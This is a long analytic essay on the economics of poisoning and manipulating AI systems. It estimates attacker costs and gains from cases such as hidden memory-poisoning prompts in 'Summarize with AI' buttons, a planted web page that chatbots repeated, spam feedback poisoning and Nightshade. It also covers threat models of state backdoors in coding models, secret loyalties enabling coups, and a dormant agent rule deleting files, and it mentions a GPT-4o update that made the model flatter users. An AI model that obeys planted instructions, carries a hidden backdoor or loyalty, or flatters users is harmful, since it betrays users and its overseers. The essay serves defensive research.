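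Sellers want chatbots to recommend their products. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking a button opens an AI assistant with a prompt that asks for a summary and also tries to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it doesn't affect training. The instruction goes into the assistant's memory, which is the set of notes it keeps about one user between conversations. The manipulation therefore affects only that user and ends when they delete the note. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many extra sales they produced.

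The buttons cost almost nothing, since free tools can generate them. Suppose 1,000 people a month click one, the instruction survives in 10% of cases, and one in 100 of those users later makes an extra purchase worth $20 in profit. The company would gain $20 a month. Hardly any business would poison training data for that, but it may be enough to justify adding a line to a button. The main downside is the risk to the company's reputation, which is probably small as long as the companies remain unnamed.

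A single false web page can also work. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain, a BBC reporter, describes publishing a page that named him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. This took him 20 minutes, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. At $60 an hour, his time would have cost $20. The page can't have entered the models' training data in a day, so this was retrieval manipulation too.

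Germain picked a subject with no competitors, so his test is another example of a data void. A company that wants to be called the best maker of running shoes has to outweigh thousands of existing reviews. The trick is most useful to sellers in small markets, such as a clinic offering an unusual treatment, where few independent sources exist and a single customer may be worth thousands of dollars.

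An industry now sells visibility in chatbot answers under the name generative engine optimisation (GEO). According to Demos, the work includes writing new material for brands and editing existing content on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Developers also collect pages like these for training, so a campaign aimed at web search may change a later model at no extra cost. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

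There is better evidence of what investors pay for GEO businesses than of what customers gain from them. In November 2025 the software company Adobe agreed to buy Semrush, which sells tools for visibility in search engines and chatbots, for $1.9 billion. The price shows that Adobe expects companies to keep paying for visibility. We can't use it to estimate the value of manipulation, because Semrush already had a large search business and much of what such firms sell is monitoring and honest editing. A useful study would randomly vary a product's visibility in chatbot answers and measure the effect on its sales.

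### Spammers who reported their own mail as legitimate

Gmail is the clearest known case of criminals attacking a deployed system's training. Google says its spam filter relies on machine learning "powered by user feedback", which includes users marking messages as "not spam". In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups had been reporting huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

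This is feedback poisoning for profit. Bursztein did not say how much the spammers spent, how much extra spam got through or what it earned. The repeated attempts suggest the attackers expected to gain, but they may have been wrong, or the attempts may have come from different groups that each tried once and gave up.

The attack mostly requires accounts. At $1 each, the price assumed for leaderboard accounts, 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000. If the false reports let 10 million extra messages through before Google retrained the filter, the attack would break even at 0.1 cents of revenue per message. Someone who already controls stolen accounts would pay much less. The spammers' gain probably lasts only until Google retrains the filter, as the filter's owner does in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

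There seems to be no confirmed attack of this kind on a commercial chatbot, but ratings from ordinary users have changed one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that normally kept flattery in check. This was not an attack, and the ratings came from a vast number of people, so the episode doesn't show that a small group could do the same. It does show that a developer can quickly notice and reverse a broad change, though a narrow one, such as a preference for one brand, would be harder to spot.

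### Protesters

Nightshade alters pictures in ways that people hardly notice but that mislead image models trained on them. Its makers, at the University of Chicago, released it free in January 2024 and reported 250,000 downloads in five days. In their experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt the images that one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion produced for a chosen prompt. They say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that developers buy licences instead.

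A developer with this choice would prefer licences if

ℓ < u + h

where ℓ is the price of a licence for one picture, u is the cost of scraping and cleaning it, and h is the expected harm from poison that survives cleaning. If a licence costs $1 and scraping and cleaning cost 0.1 cents, h has to exceed 99.9 cents per picture, or almost $1 million for a million pictures. A good detector keeps h well below that. In 2025 researchers presented one, LightShed, and reported that it recognised pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time in their tests.

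The people who use Nightshade don't collect the licence fees that others would receive if it worked. If licensing earned 10,000 artists $50 a year each, they would gain $500,000 a year in total. But one artist's pictures barely change the chance of success, so an artist who cared only about money would leave the work to others. Those who take part presumably value the protest or want to protect their own style.

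V also works differently here because a protest can succeed without changing any model. If developers stop taking an artist's pictures because they fear poison, the protest has succeeded, even if the poison wouldn't have worked. In that case, p depends on what developers believe about the poison.

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, has a more hostile aim. Its anonymous organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. They ask website owners to direct AI crawlers to a supply of poisoned text, including computer code with subtle errors. The Register, a technology news site, reported that some of the organisers claimed to work for large American AI companies and that the 250-document result had partly inspired them.

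Poison Fountain's supporters count damage to a model as a gain in itself, whereas a seller gains only if the damage brings in sales. A certified bound on damage would therefore limit what the supporters can achieve, but a developer could infer little from it about a seller's profit. The supporters also benefit from having many volunteers, each of whom pays only for a little web hosting. But the text Poison Fountain supplies is open to anyone, including developers who want to filter it out.

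No developer has reported that Nightshade or Poison Fountain harmed a commercial model, and no outside researcher seems to have measured such an effect. Laboratory results show that Nightshade can work when its images reach a model unfiltered, but there are no such results for Poison Fountain.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said these claims were seriously exaggerated and that its commercial projects, including its large language models, had not been affected.

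The company then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. It had reason to play down the harm in public but to claim as much as possible in court, and even that claim was far below the rumoured losses. The true loss may therefore have been about $1 million or less, although a company can't always recover every loss through a lawsuit.

According to press reports, the intern had tampered with code and was unhappy about how the company allocated computing power. If so, he sabotaged training but did not poison data. The case still helps in estimating the cost of an insider's attack. There is no sign that the intern gained any money, and he lost his job and faced a large claim for damages. An imitator who expects a 50% chance of being caught and a penalty of $1.1 million would have to add $550,000 to the expected cost of an attack. Other losses may be smaller than they seem, since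 a paper the intern wrote with colleagues won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2024.

### Why there are no confirmed profitable attacks on training data

None of these cases is a confirmed attack in which someone poisoned a commercial model's training data and made money. The Gmail case comes closest, but Google confirmed only that attackers tried. Perhaps few people have tried, attacks have succeeded unnoticed, or attackers have found easier ways to get what they want.

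If few people have tried to manipulate AI data, careful searches should find almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues' search for hijacked web domains found almost nothing, and Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempts to rig its votes. Attempts should also become more common as word spreads that poisoning is feasible. Poison Fountain appeared about three months after Souly and colleagues published their 250-document result, but its organisers are protesters, and there has been no comparable sign of activity from people seeking a profit.

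If detection is poor, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none. Suppose attackers have poisoned 20 commercial models and each attack has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none is publicly known is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With a 50% chance per attack, it would be about one in a million. Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they find. If attacks have gone undetected or unreported, better tools for finding backdoors should turn up old ones, possibly several at once, and leaks and court cases should reveal successes that audits missed. The Social Design Agency's files could have revealed such a success, but according to the published accounts, they contain plans, screenshots and activity targets, and no evidence that the agency changed a trained model.

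Researchers have found that attackers often manipulate AI systems by means other than poisoning, as we would expect if those means are easier. Sellers hide instructions in buttons, propagandists publish pages for chatbots to find, and model developers test many versions privately on a leaderboard. Germain got his result within a day, while someone who poisons pretraining data may wait months and never learn whether it worked. If this explanation is right, poisoning should become more common as developers get better at resisting retrieval manipulation. Anthropic sharply reduced the success of hidden instructions between two of its models, which suggests that the alternatives may not stay this easy.

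Sellers and most propagandists have cheaper methods available, which would explain why few of them have tried poisoning. This explanation is less convincing for someone who wants a backdoor in a particular model, because a planted web page may not give them the same lasting, hidden control. Such an attacker would also try hardest to avoid detection, so the lack of known cases is weakest as evidence about the attacks that could do the most harm.

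## Estimating the payoff from markets where it has been measured

Researchers have estimated what spammers and buyers of fake reviews spend and earn, although both groups, like data poisoners, keep their accounts private. Nobody has applied these methods to AI training data, but some of the figures help estimate what a seller would gain by poisoning a chatbot.

### The price of a fake review

A seller who knowingly pays $20 for manipulation expects to gain at least $20 from it, so the price is a lower bound on the manipulation's expected value to the seller, which is pV in the formula for expected net gain. If the seller also risks a penalty, pV must be higher still.

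*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit people to buy a product and give it five stars. The seller refunds the price once the review appears. Research assistants joined the groups and identified about 1,500 such products over nine months. About 15% of these products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24.

The refund costs the seller less than it seems to, because Amazon passes on most of the purchase price. Without an extra payment, the cost is

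cost of one review = P(1 − λ + τ + F + c)

where P is the product's price, λ is the share of the price left after production costs, τ is sales tax (6.56%), F is PayPal's fee (2.9%) and c is Amazon's commission, usually 8% or 15%. An ordinary sale earns P(λ − c), so the number of extra sales needed to pay for one review is

Q = (1 − λ + τ + F + c)/(λ − c)

For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, with an 8% commission, a fake review costs the seller about $19 and a sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales per review to break even. That number rises to 8.1 if the product costs $20 to make and falls to 1.1 if it costs $10. At a given price, fake reviews therefore pay best for products that are cheap to make, which will often be the worse ones.

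The same arithmetic explains why fake criticism of competitors is probably rare on Amazon. Reviewing a rival's $25 product would cost about $27, since the rival keeps the proceeds of the sale, and any customers the rival lost would be spread over all the other sellers. Someone who poisons a chatbot against a rival would also share the benefit with the rival's other competitors.

He and his colleagues found about 23 active groups on an average day in 2020, with 568 requests for reviews in each, or about 13,000 requests. Many were duplicates. If half were duplicates and each of the others led to one $19 review, sellers spent about $125,000 a day. They must have expected to get at least that much back, but they could have been wrong, so this lower bound on the payoff needs checking against the reviews' actual effects.

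### What the reviews achieved

After a seller started recruiting reviewers, the product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of reviews per week roughly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. After the seller stopped recruiting, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products less than 60 days old at the start, more than a fifth of new ratings were one star two months after recruiting ended.

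Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, but half of the deletions came more than 53 days after posting. Most campaigns lasted less than a month, so the sellers had collected much of their gain before Amazon acted.

Sellers also tended to cut prices and buy more advertising during a campaign, which could explain some of the extra sales. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used a mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around then, and so got little benefit, with products whose sellers had recruited at other times. The products recruited for at other times ended up with a sales rank about 31% lower (1 is the best-selling product). The paper gives 45.5%, but its estimate is a change of −0.375 in the logarithm of the rank, and e^(−0.375) is 0.69.

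This is fairly good evidence that fake reviews increase sales, but it is less clear that they increase profits. The four extra units a week include refunded purchases by the paid reviewers. Reviews rose by roughly five a week over the same period, so these purchases could account for the whole increase in sales. The comparison with the March products partly avoids this problem, because those sellers were also paying people to buy. But it measures sales rank, and a better rank doesn't show that the seller recovered the cost.

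Suppose all four extra sales are genuine and the seller of the $25 product buys 15 reviews for about $290. At a profit of $8 a sale, the seller needs nine weeks to recover that money, and by then much of the effect has probably faded. If the product costs only $10 to make, it takes about four weeks. The market probably consists mostly of sellers with high margins, plus some who don't realize they are losing money.

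To use prices in the same way for AI data, researchers would need a market in which customers pay a known amount for a specific result, such as planted praise in a training set. The prices published so far, such as that of Clock Tower X's contract, don't meet this standard. Researchers would also need evidence of repeat purchases, since a first purchase shows only what the buyer hoped for. Repeat purchases suggest that the earlier ones were worth the money, provided that the buyer could see the results.

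### Comparing sellers with different incentives

When researchers can't observe manipulation directly, they can check whether suspicious patterns are strongest among the people who would gain most from it. He et al. describe two well-known studies that did this.

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) argued that independent hotels with single-property owners gain more from faking reviews than other hotels do, because a chain that gets caught risks the reputation of all its hotels. They compared reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with reviews on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could post, which makes a fake much more expensive. If independent hotels do unusually well on TripAdvisor compared with Expedia, fake reviews are a likely reason.

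Suppose independent hotels average 4.2 stars on the open site and 4.0 on the other, while chain hotels average 4.1 and 4.05. If travellers who use the open site are more generous, both kinds of hotel should score higher there by about the same amount. The independents' gap is 0.15 stars larger than the chains', and this excess is the sign of manipulation. Mayzlin and colleagues made this comparison and found results consistent with faking.

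Luca and Zervas (2016) treated the reviews that Yelp's software filtered out as a stand-in for fakes. Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants that had low ratings, were independent or faced more close competitors. But this result depends on what the filter looks for. Yelp was less likely to filter long reviews, while the reviews that Amazon deleted were longer than average. The studies also differ on ratings. The Amazon products that He and colleagues studied had slightly higher ratings than their competitors, although earlier fake reviews may have raised them. The studies agree more about who cheats, since almost none of the Amazon sellers were well-known brands and filtered Yelp reviews were more common for independent restaurants.

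Neither method works everywhere. Mayzlin and colleagues' comparison would fail on Amazon, where 98% of the deleted reviews came from people who had bought the product. Both methods also measure how much manipulation there is, which is only weak evidence of what it earns. If independent hotels fake more reviews, they probably expect a larger net gain, but that gain could be $50 or $50,000.

A version for AI would compare two models from the same developer, one trained on open web pages and one on text that is hard for outsiders to add to, such as licensed books and newspapers. If small sellers with much to gain did better against large brands in the first model than in the second, that would suggest someone had planted praise. Developers would have to cooperate, since outsiders can't train such a pair at full scale. The test also couldn't distinguish poisoning from ordinary publicity, because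 a small seller with enthusiastic customers would produce the same pattern.

### Counting a spammer's sales

Estimates of what spammers earn used to differ enormously. *Show Me the Money* (Kanich, Weaver and colleagues) cites a 2008 claim that a single botnet, a network of hijacked computers, was earning close to $2 million a day, and analyses suggesting that spammers make almost nothing. Surveys didn't settle the matter. In a 2004 poll, 13% of respondents said they had bought medicines advertised by spam, which would mean more than 30 million customers in the United States alone.

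The same team had already studied that botnet, called Storm, and estimated its revenue at no more than $9,500 a day. They let Storm infect computers they controlled, which then relayed instructions to the machines that sent the spam. The researchers changed the links in some of these instructions so that spam recipients who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy recorded what visitors tried to buy and showed an error message at the checkout.

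| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent in 26 days | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 attempts were worth $2,732, or one sale of about $100 for every 12 million emails. The researchers estimated they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which implies revenue for the whole network of around $7,000 a day on average and $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the higher rate, a year's revenue would have been about $3.5 million.

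Independent spam services reportedly charged a little under $80 per million emails at the time, so sending this many would have cost more than $25,000. Anyone who paid that price would have lost about nine-tenths of the money, even before the pharmacy took its share. The researchers' explanation is that the people who ran Storm also sold the drugs, so their main cost was a few programmers. An outsider can therefore greatly overestimate C for an attacker who already owns the equipment.

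With only 28 sales observed, the average over many repeats of the campaign could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 40. The researchers also had to assume that visitors who reached the checkout would have paid, and that their 1.5% was typical of the rest. Even so, an error of 50% is small compared with the gap between $9,500 and $2 million.

Kanich and colleagues later found a way to count orders without infiltrating anything. Most online shops number their orders in sequence. If a researcher gets order number 1,000 on Monday and order number 1,500 on Friday, the shop took 499 other orders in between. The team made 156 purchases over three weeks in early 2011 and estimated that seven large pharmacy programmes together received more than 82,000 orders a month, and three sellers of counterfeit software more than 37,000.

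These figures are upper limits, because the shops assigned an order number before checking the customer's card. Visa had reported that banks declined 14% of online and similar purchases. At $100 an order, the average in the Storm study, the pharmacies took in at most $8.2 million a month, or about $7 million after declined cards. The advertisers typically received 30% to 50% of each sale, so they shared perhaps $2 million to $3.5 million a month. Their individual profits depend on how many of them there were and what they spent, neither of which can be worked out from order numbers. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and Jordan, 2012) later looked inside such pharmacy businesses.

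A researcher could buy something every week from small shops in a narrow market and use the order numbers to see whether orders jump when a developer releases a new AI model that recommends one of them. Comparing that shop with similar ones the model doesn't mention would show whether demand had risen for other reasons. This would measure the value of a recommendation without the shop's cooperation, and it would include customers who read the chatbot's advice and went to the shop later without clicking a link. Researchers would still need something like leaked accounts to find out whether anybody had paid for the recommendation.

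### Attacks that succeed but lose money

Most people take few precautions online, yet most come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by distinguishing a single attack from a business of attacking many people. Someone whose bank password is their dog's name is easy to rob once an attacker knows the name. But a criminal who attacks a million strangers this way has to learn a million dogs' names, most of which are useless.

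Suppose it costs a thief $1 to find out one name, and one name in 10,000 gives access to an account from which the thief can take $2,000. A million names cost $1 million and yield 100 accounts worth $200,000 in total, so the thief loses $800,000. Victims and security researchers see the 100 successful thefts, which make the method look easy and dangerous.

An attacker would do better by finding the profitable victims in advance. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) shows why this becomes much harder when they are rare. For example, a test might recognise 90% of good targets but also wrongly pick out 1% of everyone else, with each attack costing $20 and each success worth $500. If one person in 100 is a good target, nearly half of the attacks succeed, for an average return of $238 before costs. If only one person in 10,000 is a good target, fewer than 1% of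 attacks succeed and the average return is about $4.50. That is less than the $20 cost of an attack, so the attacker gives up and the few good targets are left alone.

Kanich and colleagues object that Herley and Florêncio lack data on what attackers earn and so have to argue from economics. An attack can also be profitable with a tiny success rate. One sale in 12 million spam emails was apparently enough for Storm's operators, because each additional email cost them almost nothing. Florêncio and Herley's argument therefore applies best to attacks that take some effort for each victim.

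Herley distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. A scalable attack costs about the same however many people it reaches, while a targeted attack requires work on each person and is profitable only if the attacker can find the few who are worth much more than average. Once poisoned training data are in a model, the attack is scalable, and in this respect more like spam than password guessing, because reaching another million users costs the attacker nothing.

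Getting the data into the model is the expensive part, and the argument about averages does apply to it. A seller who tries ten models and changes one has to recover the cost of all ten attempts. Published experiments are a poor guide to the average because they mostly report successful attacks on models the researchers chose. To apply Florêncio and Herley's reasoning properly, researchers would need a record of every attempt, including those that filters stopped or later training erased.

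### An estimate for one seller

Consider a seller who wants a chatbot to recommend a product to people asking what to buy. The value of success is

V = N × Δr × b × m × T

where N is the number of relevant questions a month, Δr is the increase in the share of answers that recommend the product, b is the number of extra purchases per extra recommendation, m is the profit on each purchase and T is the number of months for which the effect lasts.

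The range for Δr runs from the shift in brand preference that Graf and colleagues measured after fine-tuning to the shift they measured before it. The profits are close to those on the $25 product. The low figure for T is the two months that Claude Opus 5 spent as Anthropic's leading model. The ranges for N and b are guesses.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a month (N) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
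| Increase in recommendations (Δr) | 2.6 points | 7 points | 19 points |
| Purchases per extra recommendation (b) | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Profit per purchase (m) | $8 | $10 | $13 |
| Months (T) | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Value of success (V) | $0.83 | $350 | $148,000 |

In the middle case, the chatbot makes 700 extra recommendations a month, which lead to seven purchases and $70 in profit. The low and high cases are unlikely, because they assume all five inputs are at their worst or best together.

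The cost depends on whether 250 documents are enough to steer a model, as they were to plant a backdoor, or whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data. The next table uses the earlier prices for web comments and a training set of 10 trillion tokens. It assumes a 50% chance of success and no penalty for an attempt, so the break-even value is twice the cost. The chance of success covers only getting the text into the training data and having the model learn from it, because Δr already includes the effect of later fine-tuning.

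| Poison needed | Cost | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | $630 | $1,260 |
| 0.001% of tokens | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| 0.1% of tokens | $15 million | $30 million |

A seller in the middle case would lose money even with the cheapest attack, which would cost $630 for a success worth $350. If the other inputs stayed the same, the seller would need 36,000 relevant questions a month to break even. In the high case, the cheapest attack would be very profitable, but one that needed 0.001% of the tokens would not. Graf and colleagues used 0.1% of the tokens to get their 19-point shift, so assuming the same shift from 250 documents heavily favours the attacker.

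To find out which input matters most, we can change one at a time and keep the rest at their middle values.

| Input changed | Value at its low figure | Value at its high figure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a month | $35 | $3,500 |
| Purchases per extra recommendation | $70 | $1,750 |
| Increase in recommendations | $130 | $950 |
| Months | $140 | $840 |
| Profit per purchase | $280 | $455 |

The number of questions has the largest effect, partly because its range is the widest. But a particular seller may be able to estimate it well from the number of web searches for similar products. That seller would be most uncertain about purchases per recommendation, which is also the input that researchers could do most to measure more precisely. A shop can count people who click a link in a chatbot's answer and then buy, but that count misses people who buy elsewhere and includes people who would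 have bought the product anyway.

The inputs aren't independent either. A product that 100,000 people ask about every month usually has many reviews, and planted praise has to compete with all of them. A large N therefore tends to go with a small Δr, which makes the high case even less likely. The Pravda audits, in which the links clustered in data voids, also support this pattern.

A seller in a small market may do better if each customer is worth a lot. Suppose a clinic earns $2,000 from each new patient, and 1,000 people a month ask a chatbot about its treatment. If planted text raises recommendations by 19 percentage points because little else exists on the subject, and one extra recommendation in 500 brings in a patient, the clinic gains $760 a month. Over five months that is $3,800, three times the break-even value for 250 documents. But the clinic could probably get the same result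 by publishing a few web pages for the chatbot to find, as Germain did with his hot-dog story.

Fake reviews would also be a better investment for the seller in the middle case. Fifteen of them cost about $290 and might bring in as many as 17 extra sales a month for a short time, compared with seven from a successful poisoning attack that costs $630. But for a company that already pays someone to praise its products on forums, the $350 would be nearly all profit.

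### Problems in applying these figures to AI

The estimate treats a planted comment like a fake review, but it ignores the delay before a comment can affect sales. A review can affect them as soon as it appears, while a comment has no effect until the next model is released, which took about four months or more for GPT-5.5. Many of the products with fake reviews were young, with a median age of 156 days when their sellers started recruiting, and some may not have stayed on sale for long. If 5% of products go off sale each month, an eight-month delay reduces the middle case from $350 to about $230. Uncertainty about N and b changes the estimate much more, and developers who reuse old web pages in later models could reverse the reduction.

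A bigger difference is that a poisoner pays for every comment in advance and can't check whether any of them reached the training set. A seller on Amazon refunds the reviewer only after the review is online, so a review that never appears costs the seller little. An intermediary could offer to charge the poisoner only for text that got into the training set, but couldn't prove that any of it did.

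Competitors may also plant praise and cancel out the effect. If four rivals plant as much as the seller, any of the five could still lose by stopping, because the model would then favour the other four. All five could spend $630 on every new generation of models and gain nothing as a group. A researcher who compared their sales before and after would find no effect, even though each seller had a reason to continue. Luca and Zervas found that suspicious reviews are more common among restaurants with more close competitors, which fits this pattern.

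A seller would also have trouble telling whether the attack had worked. Someone who normally sells 16 units a week sells about 70 a month, and that figure typically varies by about eight through chance. The middle case adds seven sales a month, which is less than that variation. The seller could instead ask the chatbot for recommendations many times before and after the release of a new model. Detecting a rise from 20% to 27% in how often it recommends the product would take roughly 600 questions to each version, which is affordable. But the new model would differ from the old one in many other ways, so the rise might have happened without the planted text.

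Buyers of fake reviews can track their ratings and sales from week to week, so those who are losing money can find out and stop. A busy market in fake reviews is therefore reasonable evidence that many buyers profit. People who paid to have training data poisoned would learn much less from experience. Some might keep paying for a service that had never changed a model, and its price would then reflect only what they hoped to gain.

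## Surveys and expert judgement on high-value attackers

The attackers who might gain most from poisoning are states that want a backdoor in a rival's systems and insiders who want a model to serve them in secret. Review prices and order numbers help show what dishonest sellers and spammers gain, but there are no comparable prices or records for these attackers, and no confirmed cases to count. Estimates of their gain therefore rest on the judgement of practitioners who answer surveys about their own organisations and analysts who reason about what a compromised model could do.

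### What practitioners report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, mostly in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government, and asked which attack on machine learning would affect their organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, the most common answer, and four chose backdoors. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.) These answers reflect worry more than experience, since only five of the organisations had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and one security analyst thought they looked "futuristic". Kumar and colleagues suspect that many people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse within a day of its release in 2016.

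Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced. Twenty-four (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only two (1.4% of all respondents) described poisoning. Nine others gave no usable description. Even if all nine had seen poisoning, the total would be 11 people, or 8% of respondents.

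One of the two descriptions gives rare evidence of an insider's motive. Employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, feared that automation would replace them and either stalled or sabotaged the work. If sabotage delays the job losses by three months, a full-time labeller on $15 an hour earns about $7,800 more in wages. Working slowly causes the same delay with less risk of dismissal, so sabotage may not be the better choice even for them.

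Grosse and colleagues also asked about a threat they had invented, in which altered training data would delete a model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Some of the concern recorded in surveys therefore comes from people who would worry about any threat listed.

Later surveys give much higher figures. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,001 security managers in Britain and the United States for IO, which sells compliance software and so benefits when companies feel threatened. Of these managers, 26% said their organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) repeats the figure without questioning it. If the figure were right, about 780 of these organisations would have been victims in one year, and public cases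 should be easy to find. The rise from 1.4% to 26% probably has more to do with who answered and how than with a wave of attacks. Grosse and colleagues read each description and excluded data breaches and stolen computing power, which readers can't do when they have only a percentage.

Concern remains high in 2026. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) describes a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders by the consultancy PwC. More than half of those asked about AI-enabled attacks put data poisoning in their top five. Independent surveys remain small. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) covered only 12 professionals, some of them recruited through a 2023 conference. Those with a background in security worried more about attacks, while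 a background in machine learning made no significant difference. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a poll of security managers will show more concern than a poll of people who build models.

### Who can reach the data

Practitioners are better placed to say who has access to their training data than whether someone has secretly tampered with it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to the training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. Only 4.7% let outsiders both access the training data and submit inputs to the finished model, as most backdoor attacks require.

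Researchers had mostly assumed easier conditions for attackers. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and in the other three the attacker could alter more. This gap matters less for language models, because the backdoors in more recent experiments needed a far smaller share.

Attackers could also reach some of the closed training sets through public data. A tenth of the practitioners who kept outsiders away from their data had taken more than three-quarters of it from public sources. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models built by others, so an attacker who poisoned one popular model could reach many of these organisations without touching their data.

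### Attacks that nobody notices

A survey can count only what respondents have noticed, or think they have. If t is the true share of organisations that attackers have poisoned, d the share of victims who notice, and f the share of other organisations that mistake something else for poisoning, the reported share is

R = td + (1 − t)f

If nobody reported poisoning by mistake, the 1.4% in the 2022 survey fits a true rate of 1.4% if every victim noticed, and fits 14% equally well if only one in ten did. IO's 26% fits either rate if between 25% and 29% of unaffected organisations blamed poisoning for some other problem. The two surveys together therefore provide very little information about t.

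Nobody has a good estimate of d, the chance that an attack is noticed. Grosse and colleagues asked participants in 2023 to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers spread so widely around 50 that the researchers discarded the question. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 31% didn't know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past year. More than half admitted to withholding reports of breaches, so public case counts are even less complete than anonymous surveys.

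More reported incidents can also be a sign of better detection. Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), a survey of 201 American security leaders, found the highest incident rates where a chief information security officer ran security, and attributed this to better monitoring. The threats these leaders worried about least had the highest incident rates. Those threats included forms of retrieval manipulation but not data poisoning. Still, the mismatch is a reason to distrust rankings of threats by how much leaders worry about them.

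Surveys, like public case counts, are least informative about attackers who need to stay hidden, so d is probably lowest for the attackers with the most to gain.

### Why the value could be enormous

Suppose an intelligence agency would pay $100,000 for access to an average company's network. If it could make a popular coding model write the same hidden flaw into software that 5,000 companies install, V would be $500 million. The agency probably wouldn't want most of those networks, but a few might be worth far more than the average.

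Hershkovitz argues that poisoning could distort intelligence assessments, military targeting, cyber defence and financial monitoring. Two of his points are especially relevant to V. A state can plant a dormant backdoor in peacetime and use it in a crisis, when one wrong decision matters most. And human analysts may miss the error, because they consult the same sources the model learned from, such as Wikipedia. An attacker could also gain from doubt alone, since a military that suspects its model has to spend time and money checking it, or do without it.

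His four main cases are much weaker than his argument, because none shows a state gaining anything from a backdoor in a trained model. Tay's users wanted amusement more than strategic advantage, and nobody has shown that the Pravda network changed a trained model. The other two cases are research studies, one by Carlini and colleagues on web datasets and one on doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

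*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers models with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their users but advance the interests of one person or small group when an opportunity arises. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems took over enough of their work, a leader who secretly controlled the systems would no longer need that cooperation. A model with a secret loyalty that helped build its successors might also pass the loyalty on. V would then be the value of controlling a country, which may be the largest gain open to an attacker and can't sensibly be priced in money.

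The most likely attackers in this scenario are senior people at an AI company or in a government. Poisoned data would be only one of their methods, since someone who runs the training process can change it directly. The scenario also depends on AI systems taking over far more military and government work than they do now.

### The steps that must all hold

For a state or insider to collect such a prize through poisoned data, seven things have to happen:

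1. The poisoned data enter the training set of a model that the target will use.
2. The model learns the behaviour, and when to show it.
3. The behaviour survives later training and the developer's tests.
4. The target adopts that model and keeps it long enough.
5. The trigger, or the right occasion, reaches the model.
6. The model has enough authority to act, for example to delete files or send data.
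7. Nobody stops it or repairs the damage in time.

The later steps follow *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, in which Satoshi Matsuoka traces how a dormant rule in a widely used AI agent could lead to the mass deletion of files and backups. Researchers have demonstrated the parts separately, but he found no public record up to 5 August 2026 of anyone completing the whole sequence.

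If each of the seven steps has a 90% chance of success, the attack succeeds 48% of the time. At 50% per step it succeeds 0.8% of the time, and at 30% it succeeds 0.02% of the time. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree about the attack's chance of success by a factor of more than 2,000.

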